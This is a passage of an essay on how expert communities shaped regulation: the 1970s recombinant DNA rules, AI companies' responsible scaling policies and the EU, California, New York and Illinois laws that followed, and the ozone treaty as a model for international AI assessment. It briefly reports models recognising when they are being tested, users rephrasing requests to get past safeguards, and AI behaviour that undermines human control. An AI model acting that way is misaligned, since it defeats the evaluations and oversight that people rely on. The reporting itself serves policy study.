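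Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that the scientists concentrated on the hazards of experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and possible misuse. The historian Susan Wright treats Congress's failure to regulate private research as the decisive event, because it left oversight within the scientific community. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and society, has criticised the later use of Asilomar as a model, arguing that it lets scientists decide which questions about a technology deserve public attention.

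The record supports much of this, though some omissions were more serious than others. Law and ethics made up one of the conference's five subject areas, but the lawyers spoke mostly about liability and regulation. The scientists had at least a partial excuse for leaving out weapons, because the treaty banning biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force a month after the conference. However, the treaty has no verification system, and the scientists who understood the new technique best could have said what it might mean for weapons. Commerce is the clearest case of a translation limit. The scientists named large-scale use as a possible future problem, but NIH had no power over companies and Congress did not give it any. Some firms later submitted their plans to the committee voluntarily.

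Excluding the public is harder to justify, and Scheffler's research weakens the usual defence that outsiders would have crippled the science. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge despite the ordinance. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers reasoned that Cambridge had already had its fight over DNA, while neighbouring towns remained unpredictable. Biogen even helped the city revive the ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed in 1978, and extend it to large-scale production. Another company, the Genetics Institute, abandoned a site in nearby Somerville, which had no rules, when residents objected.

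By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules did not drive the industry away, though they may not have attracted it either, since the universities would have drawn companies there anyway.

### Would the guidelines have come without the scientists?

The comparison Haas recommends, between countries with and without an active expert community, is little help here because the warning crossed borders so quickly. Britain wrote its own guidelines in 1976, and they resembled the American ones, but Britain was responding to the same group of scientists. In June 1974 Kornberg, a biochemist at the University of Leicester, wrote to Berg that he had already taken the American scientists' 1973 appeal to two committees (Kornberg, 1974). A British working party then met to decide how to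 respond to the Berg letter.

NIH's actions before the Berg letter are a better clue. In 1972 it set up a biohazards committee for its own laboratories. At the urging of Andrew Lewis, one of its virologists, it also began asking outside researchers to sign an agreement on precautions before they received certain hybrid viruses. Some recipients broke the agreement. Without the letter, NIH might have continued with limited measures like these, which would have been weaker than the 1976 guidelines and covered fewer laboratories.

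The content of the guidelines is also evidence of the scientists' influence. The system of matching containment to estimated risk came from Asilomar, and the committee used one of the conference's working papers as a template. The scientists had requested the committee in their letter. The documents show every step that Löblová looks for when tracing expert influence.

Some regulation would probably have come later anyway, perhaps when companies began to build factories or after a laboratory accident. Legislators or an existing regulator might then have been in charge, with biologists as one voice among several. Public pressure alone is unlikely to have produced rules by 1976, because the public learned of the danger from scientists. Even in Cambridge, where the public took part most fully, dissenting biologists were the first to raise the alarm.

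## From AI company safety policies to law

The molecular biologists of the 1970s paused their experiments before writing safety rules. In 2023 a group of AI safety researchers proposed that AI companies keep working but promise to stop if a model became more dangerous than they could handle. The European Union and three American states have since turned parts of this proposal into rules, but only the European rules include the duty to stop.

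### A promise to stop

The proposal came from ARC Evals, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and that changed its name to METR in December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things a company's policy should contain:

- limits, the test results that would show a model to be too dangerous for the company's current safeguards;
- protections, the safeguards it relies on;
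- evaluation, the procedure for catching early warning signs;
- response, a commitment to pause if a model crosses a limit and the company can't improve its safeguards quickly;
- accountability, ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its word.

In METR's example, a company's tests show that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company would then have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If it could not block the help, it could not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that capability until its security improved.

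METR hoped to win over both supporters of a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry, because companies would stop only if tests found a danger. It also saw that a careful company might pause while careless rivals raced ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A company could continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. METR regarded voluntary promises as practice for later standards, outside audits and regulation, and did not think the promises would be enough.

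Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, and thanked ARC Evals for its help. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The company placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half the tasks in a set designed to detect early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

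Anthropic planned to test its models during training each time their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as computing power. If a model set off a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, training would pause while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place, and if the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock away the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

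Anthropic was still responsible for holding itself to the policy. Its board could change the policy after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and an emergency clause let the company loosen the restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was close to causing a global catastrophe.

### Sixteen companies in Seoul

Governments took up the idea quickly. In October 2023 the British government published a list of best practices for "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, assessed Anthropic's policy against that list. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common set of commitments. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

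*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) still contained the duty to stop. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that named the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If it could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Seoul Summit*). Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of AI's dangers, welcomed the promise to stop.

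Most of the leading developers had now agreed to the remedy, but in a looser form than METR's. Companies could define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people would use it. They would seek advice on the thresholds from governments "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

### How experts wrote the European Code

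The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves the details to a Code of Practice. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code, much as the NIH committee on recombinant DNA had drafted its own rules. About 1,000 participants commented, and the final version appeared in July 2025.

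The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's section on advanced models. A company that signs the Code must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, normally based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would need and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

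Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. They must also send their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The experts therefore largely kept METR's remedy and added a regulator that could read the company's reasoning.

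The code's weak point is that each company still chooses its own test for whether a risk is acceptable. Signing is also voluntary, since companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the Act, including by demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls. Whether it can use these powers well depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow the latest developments in AI.

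Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that technology companies had weakened the Code. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the groups found model developers, including 15 American companies, had attended special workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while civil society organisations, publishers and small businesses could mostly only use emojis to vote on questions and comments. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels.

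That reply is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offered dedicated workshops to model developers, though it also mentioned plans for extra workshops with civil society organisations and businesses that build on the models. In June, as the drafting neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) again accused the Commission of giving a few leading American firms privileged access, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

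The two campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

Companies clearly had better access than other participants, but it is less clear how much this changed the text. The third draft had 16 safety commitments and the final chapter has ten, though the experts may just have merged some of them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". Meta later refused to sign the final Code. Lobbying did not remove the duty to stop, which companies may have found easier to accept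 because they would decide for themselves when it applied.

### How California lost the duty to stop

California came close to adopting a similar duty in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice sponsored the bill. In California, sponsors are outside organisations that promote a bill and often help to write it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of an AI safety research group, so members of the expert community were directly involved in the bill.

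The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He then turned to other experts, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

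Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed most of this advice, and its findings cite the report, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The bill adopted disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It required companies to describe any outside assessment but did not make assessment compulsory. Economic Security California Action and Encode were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature.

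Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the earlier veto. The law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish reports on new models and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. But the law does not forbid a company to release a dangerous model, or require it to pause if its framework contains no promise to do so.

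Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to a list from the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, exempted false statements made in good faith and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally became confidential, with summaries going to the Office of Emergency Services. Yet METR had worried about internal use from the start, because a powerful model can be stolen or get out of control before any customer uses it.

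Governor Newsom's veto removed the duty to stop before his panel had published anything. The panel's report then gave legislators a respectable case for a disclosure-based bill, which Newsom was willing to sign.

### New York and Illinois

New York repeated this sequence within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed with legislators to rewrite the bill and model it on California's law. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

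Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026, after the state senate approved it by 52 votes to 5. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard by following New York and California. Developers have an interest in similar state laws because they cost less to comply with than different ones.

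Large developers in Illinois must review their frameworks every year. They must also describe how they protect unreleased model weights and how they make sure staff follow the framework (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must publish any material change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits.

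| Text | Whom it covers | What happens if safeguards fall short | Outside check or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | One company | It pauses training or delays release | Advice from outside experts |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | They do not develop or deploy the model | None |
| EU Code, 2025 | Signatories with the most advanced models | They stop until they find the risk acceptable | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; Commission can order recalls |
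| SB 53 (California), 2025 | Large developers | No duty to stop | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | Large developers | No duty to stop | Fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois), 2026 | Large developers | No duty to stop | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

### Anthropic drops its pledge

While American legislators were leaving the duty to stop out of legislation, Anthropic, the first company to accept that duty, gave it up. On 24 February 2026, it replaced its policy with a third version that dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

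Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a limit. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

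One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Some of the pledge remains in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers models that could largely automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic promises to delay such a model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures and to delay its own models until it does. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

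The change followed earlier steps in the same direction. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself would trigger further testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below. Two months later, it decided that its level 3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders.

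Critics still felt misled. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless.

The argument about competition is serious, and METR had made it in 2023. But METR's escape clause was for a company that already faced reckless rivals, and it required that company to admit to its staff, its board and the government that its own work was unsafe. Anthropic removed its general commitment while conceding that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It did promise to report regularly on the gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry.

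California's law had been in force for almost two months and did not prevent the change. The Illinois law would not have prevented it either, since a company can change its framework if it publishes its reasons.

### Do the laws change what companies do?

Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped shape the European Code and the laws in California and New York. It has an interest in saying so, because it wants credit for an industry standard. But the order of events supports the claim, since METR had described a framework, Anthropic had adopted one and the companies at Seoul had promised to publish theirs before these rules appeared. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by Mengesha (2026), found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacked the required safeguards. The American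 laws require less on this point than leading companies had already promised.

The laws have more effect on companies that had no framework or only a vague one. They also add duties that companies could previously ignore, such as reporting incidents to the government. On paper, the main effect on Anthropic has been that it keeps a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" to satisfy the laws. It describes its scaling policy as voluntary, which lets it aim higher there than the law requires, but regulators may have little power to enforce its most ambitious promises.

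The European Code changes more, because signatories have to justify their decisions to a regulator and cannot meet its terms by publishing a framework that includes no duty to stop. The Code has also changed the work of the evaluators who began this process. In August 2025, METR (2025) released a model framework for companies to copy, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and noted that it did not necessarily represent METR's idea of a good framework.

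Without the safety researchers, the AI Act would still have required companies to manage systemic risks, and some American states would probably have passed disclosure laws. The researchers much more clearly shaped the form of these rules, which rely on a company's own plan for matching dangerous capabilities with safeguards. Mengesha points out that these plans work well for controlling one company's decision to release a model but include little on how companies and governments would act together if prevention failed.

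### Who checks the companies?

Independent audits are the second remedy that began with the evaluators. ARC Evals worked with Anthropic to test whether an early model could act on its own, and METR anticipated third-party audits in its 2023 proposal. The European Code makes outside evaluation the default for the most advanced models. A company can skip it if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searches for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

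Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Before the Illinois governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman noted that California and New York had no clear way to verify that a company follows its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from asking companies to document their safety procedures to asking them to show that the procedures work.

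The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, whereas an evaluator such as METR tries to find out whether a model is dangerous. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it. The audit should still make it harder for companies to ignore their published promises, because outsiders otherwise have little means of detecting when they do.

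The next dispute is over who may do the auditing. A draft federal bill would have the government license "independent verification organizations" for developers to hire, and Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea, according to DLA Piper (2026). *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, November 2026) describes conditions that people involved in writing federal legislation had mentioned in conversation. Auditors might have to be for-profit companies, wait before hiring former employees of AI developers, and refuse money from funders with ties to those developers. These conditions could exclude the evaluators METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. This is one person's account of private conversations, and the final conditions may be quite different.

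Some of the concern behind these conditions is reasonable. METR helped Anthropic write its policy, and an organisation that advises a company on its promises is not ideal for judging whether the company keeps them. Former employees and funders can also have divided loyalties. A rule that only for-profit companies may audit is harder to defend, because a firm that depends on fees from developers has a reason to please them. Excluding the existing evaluators would also rule out some of the few people who know how to test these models.

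## Scientific assessments and international agreements: the ozone layer and AI

A company's safety policy or a state's law has little effect on developers elsewhere, so when a danger crosses borders, experts have to persuade many governments at once. They usually do this through an international assessment, in which scientists from many countries jointly report what they know and what they still dispute. The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty through which governments ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI researchers now write international assessments too, but governments have so far responded only with declarations.

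### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that the gases drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules.

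Molina and Rowland also campaigned, warning at a press conference that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and calling for a ban on CFCs in hairsprays and similar products. The industry trade journal *Aerosol Age* responded by suggesting that the two were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists investigated.

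Consumers turned away from CFC sprays before governments banned them. In 1975 the household products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. By the time American agencies banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, almost every American company had already switched. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but the rest of Europe did not.

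The scientific case then weakened in the early 1980s, when the US National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from well over 10% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes in the same period. In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research and to adopt policies against harmful activities. The convention set no limits on CFCs and mentioned them only in an annex.

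Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s. Japanese scientists had published the first report of this seasonal loss a year earlier without realising its significance. The "ozone hole" attracted attention much as a focusing event does, even though nobody could identify a victim. Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process had caused it, but environmental groups and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it to reopen the question of controls.

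American industry dropped its opposition first. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, accepted international limits, and DuPont then announced the same position. The European Community resisted for longer. Benedick (2005), who led the American delegation, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the delegation came across an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. Some officials in Washington also opposed limits, arguing that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, but President Reagan overruled them.

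On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century, set limits on three related chemicals called halons, and restricted trade with countries that did not join. The signatories acted on a forecast. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly.

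### How assessments tightened the treaty

Scientists were flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere while diplomats in Montreal finished negotiating the treaty. The preliminary results, announced about two weeks after the signing, linked the ozone hole to chlorine. In March 1988 an international review, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. The models used to inform the treaty had not predicted the Antarctic hole or the northern losses.

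The negotiators had planned for such surprises by writing regular expert reviews into the treaty. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, set up four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The panels reported to governments before each round of revisions.

| Meeting | What governments had learned by then | What they agreed |
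|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | CFCs could destroy ozone in theory; the cause of the Antarctic hole was uncertain | Halve five CFCs and limit three halons |
| London, 1990 | Ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere; industry could cut CFCs by over 95% by 2000 | End CFCs by 2000, add other chemicals and set up a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Losses were worse than expected; nearly all CFC use could end between 1995 and 1997 | End most CFCs by 1996 and add the first controls on HCFCs and methyl bromide |

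This arrangement separated two questions that negotiators easily confuse. The scientific panel estimated how much damage continued emissions would do, and the technology panel estimated how fast industry could stop them. A government could no longer cite doubts about refrigeration technology as a reason to doubt the ozone chemistry. Tolba invited industrial and military experts onto the technology panel but favoured those whose organisations were already trying to give up the chemicals. Andersen and colleagues report that the panels published their findings without political censorship.

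The technology panel could also slow a phase-out. HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone, were one of the industry's main substitutes. In 1995 the panel concluded that ending their use by 2015 was technically possible but would cost too much, because existing cooling equipment would last beyond that date. Governments chose 2020, with ten more years for servicing old machines.

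Developing countries posed a different problem. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Rich countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs, but consumption was rising quickly elsewhere, so the treaty would have failed if poorer countries had stayed out. The fund agreed in London paid their extra costs. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol, and by 2017 governments had phased out 99% of the chemicals it controls. Andersen and colleagues expect ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine to return to their pre-1980 levels around the middle of this century.

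The treaty therefore cited the problem that Molina and Rowland had identified, eventually went well beyond the aerosol ban they had asked for, and lasted. Scholars dispute how much of this the scientists caused.

### Scientists, brokers or DuPont?

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews and on UN and State Department files, and gives the main credit to an international epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. According to Haas, its members persuaded individual officials and took over some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Above all, they influenced the US government and DuPont, which changed the situation for other governments and companies.

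DuPont's behaviour in 1988 fits this account. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the company, was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. As soon as the panel published its findings, McFarland and a colleague recommended cutting back production, and within a week senior managers announced that the company would leave the CFC business. One DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week, though the company had an interest in saying so. Haas's definition of the community also includes policymakers, so the community's influence on the American government is partly true by definition.

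Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) questions whether there was a scientific consensus for governments to follow. Litfin argues that the evidence was compatible with several policies, and that its effect depended on "knowledge brokers", people who translated the science for negotiators and chose what to emphasise. Describing the problem as chlorine building up over decades, for example, made early cuts look prudent even while the models gave different results. The negotiations support the claim that the evidence was compatible with several policies, since American and European officials had access to the same research and drew opposite conclusions from it until 1987.

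Maxwell and Briscoe look at DuPont's accounts. The aerosol ban had left American factories with spare capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay more for substitutes while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

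Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* extends this argument to the years after 1987. Falkner points out that the Ozone Trends Panel did not prescribe policy, and that most companies using CFCs still considered the 50% cut a reasonable compromise. DuPont chose to go further, and its decision changed what politicians thought possible. Governments' positions then followed those of their producers. The German company Hoechst was ready to stop early, and the European Community proposed ending CFCs by 1997. DuPont doubted that date, and the United States held out for 2000. Producers also won long deadlines for HCFCs, even though scientists had warned as early as 1988 that the most common HCFC might prove unacceptable.

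The United States also stood to gain far more from the treaty than it would spend. In the late 1980s, the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the estimated benefits would have been over $1 trillion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later used these figures to argue that self-interest explains American support. But the benefit estimates relied on scientists' forecasts of ozone loss and cancer. Without those forecasts, the EPA would have counted only costs, so the calculation was one way the scientists persuaded the government.

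The sociologist Reiner Grundmann argued in *The Strange Success of the Montreal Protocol* (1998) that no single cause, whether scientific consensus or industrial interest, can explain the protocol's success. Maxwell and Briscoe, looking at the business side, similarly concluded that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary.

DuPont abandoned its work on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation receded, and resumed it in 1986, when the threat returned. If the prospect of a new market had been enough to make DuPont support regulation, the company would have had reason to ask for it years earlier. DuPont also gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs or DuPont's replacements, and world consumption of the main CFC solvent, which had been the most profitable part of DuPont's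 remaining CFC business, fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992.

Without scientists, there would therefore probably have been no ozone treaty in the 1980s, since nobody could notice the harm from CFCs without instruments and models. Scientists had less influence over the timetable, as governments usually moved as fast as the available technology and the companies that owned it allowed.

### Methyl bromide

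Methyl bromide offers a way to test this, because it shared a treaty, expert panels and much of the underlying chemistry with CFCs. Farmers injected it into the soil to kill pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and the bromine it releases destroys ozone. Governments added it to the protocol in 1992 and later agreed that rich countries would stop using it by 2005.

Governments could request "critical use" exemptions from the methyl bromide phase-out for growers who had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, obtained exemptions in 2005 for more than a third of the methyl bromide it had used in 1991, and Californian strawberry growers continued to receive them for about another decade. Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the treaty's institutions had come to give growers' potential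 market losses more weight than precaution.

Methyl bromide is an imperfect test because oceans and plants also release it, which made the human contribution harder to establish. But it fits the pattern for HCFCs. Where users had no cheap replacement and had political influence at home, governments still adopted the experts' remedy, though years late and with exceptions. A treaty with respected scientific panels was not enough to make these phase-outs as fast as the one for CFCs.

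### How scientists assess AI

The closest AI counterpart to the ozone assessments is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the staff. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel's published list includes China but not the United States. Governments could comment through their nominees, but the writers decided what to change.

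The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. The ozone panels, by contrast, told governments that a complete phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals was essential and estimated how quickly industry could achieve it. Avoiding recommendations probably helps the AI report keep the support of countries that disagree about regulation, but it leaves politicians to work out what the findings require.

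The 2026 edition describes some harms as well documented, including AI-assisted fraud, sexual images made without consent, and the use of AI by criminal and state-linked hackers. It also reports that models are less reliable in real use than in tests, and that users can still sometimes get past safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps, though this has become harder. Open questions include whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, how many jobs it will replace, and whether progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice make biological weapons, but nobody knew how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing laboratory work would still hinder an attacker.

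According to the report, AI systems in 2025 lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so tests might miss a dangerous capability. Prominent experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and the report does not resolve the disagreement.

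Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The ozone negotiators faced a version of this in 1987. They adopted a moderate cut and a procedure for changing it, and the procedure proved more important. However, the stratosphere changed over years, while parts of the AI report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, were out of date within months.

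In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting of AI scientists to update the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities first drawn up in 2025. The new edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), was published in July and describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. It also reports that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

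More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and its steering committee included American and Chinese scientists. They could agree partly because the subject was research. The Singapore Consensus calls itself "not a policy document" and argues that rivals lose little by sharing methods for managing risk. One of its priorities is defining clear limits, or "red lines", for capabilities that would let an AI system escape oversight. But the contributors concede that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so better research will not help much unless companies have stronger reasons to use it.

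*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between gathering evidence and forming a consensus. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best example of the first and found no established process for the second. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on the second task and borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC authors meet repeatedly to debate their differences, report any disagreements that remain, and use a fixed vocabulary to express how likely each finding is. This approach would suit AI because experts are more likely to agree on which tests are useful than on the probability of catastrophe.

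Bommasani wrote before the United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in New York on 3 March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such a panel needs both freedom from political influence and enough political support for governments to accept its findings. Pursuing either can undermine the other. When Benedick proposed an intergovernmental panel on climate change in 1987, some officials hostile to environmental policy supported the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups feared that it would. In Benedick's view, those fears about the IPCC have proved largely unfounded, but the UN's AI panel is too new to judge.

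### What the declarations of 2026 require

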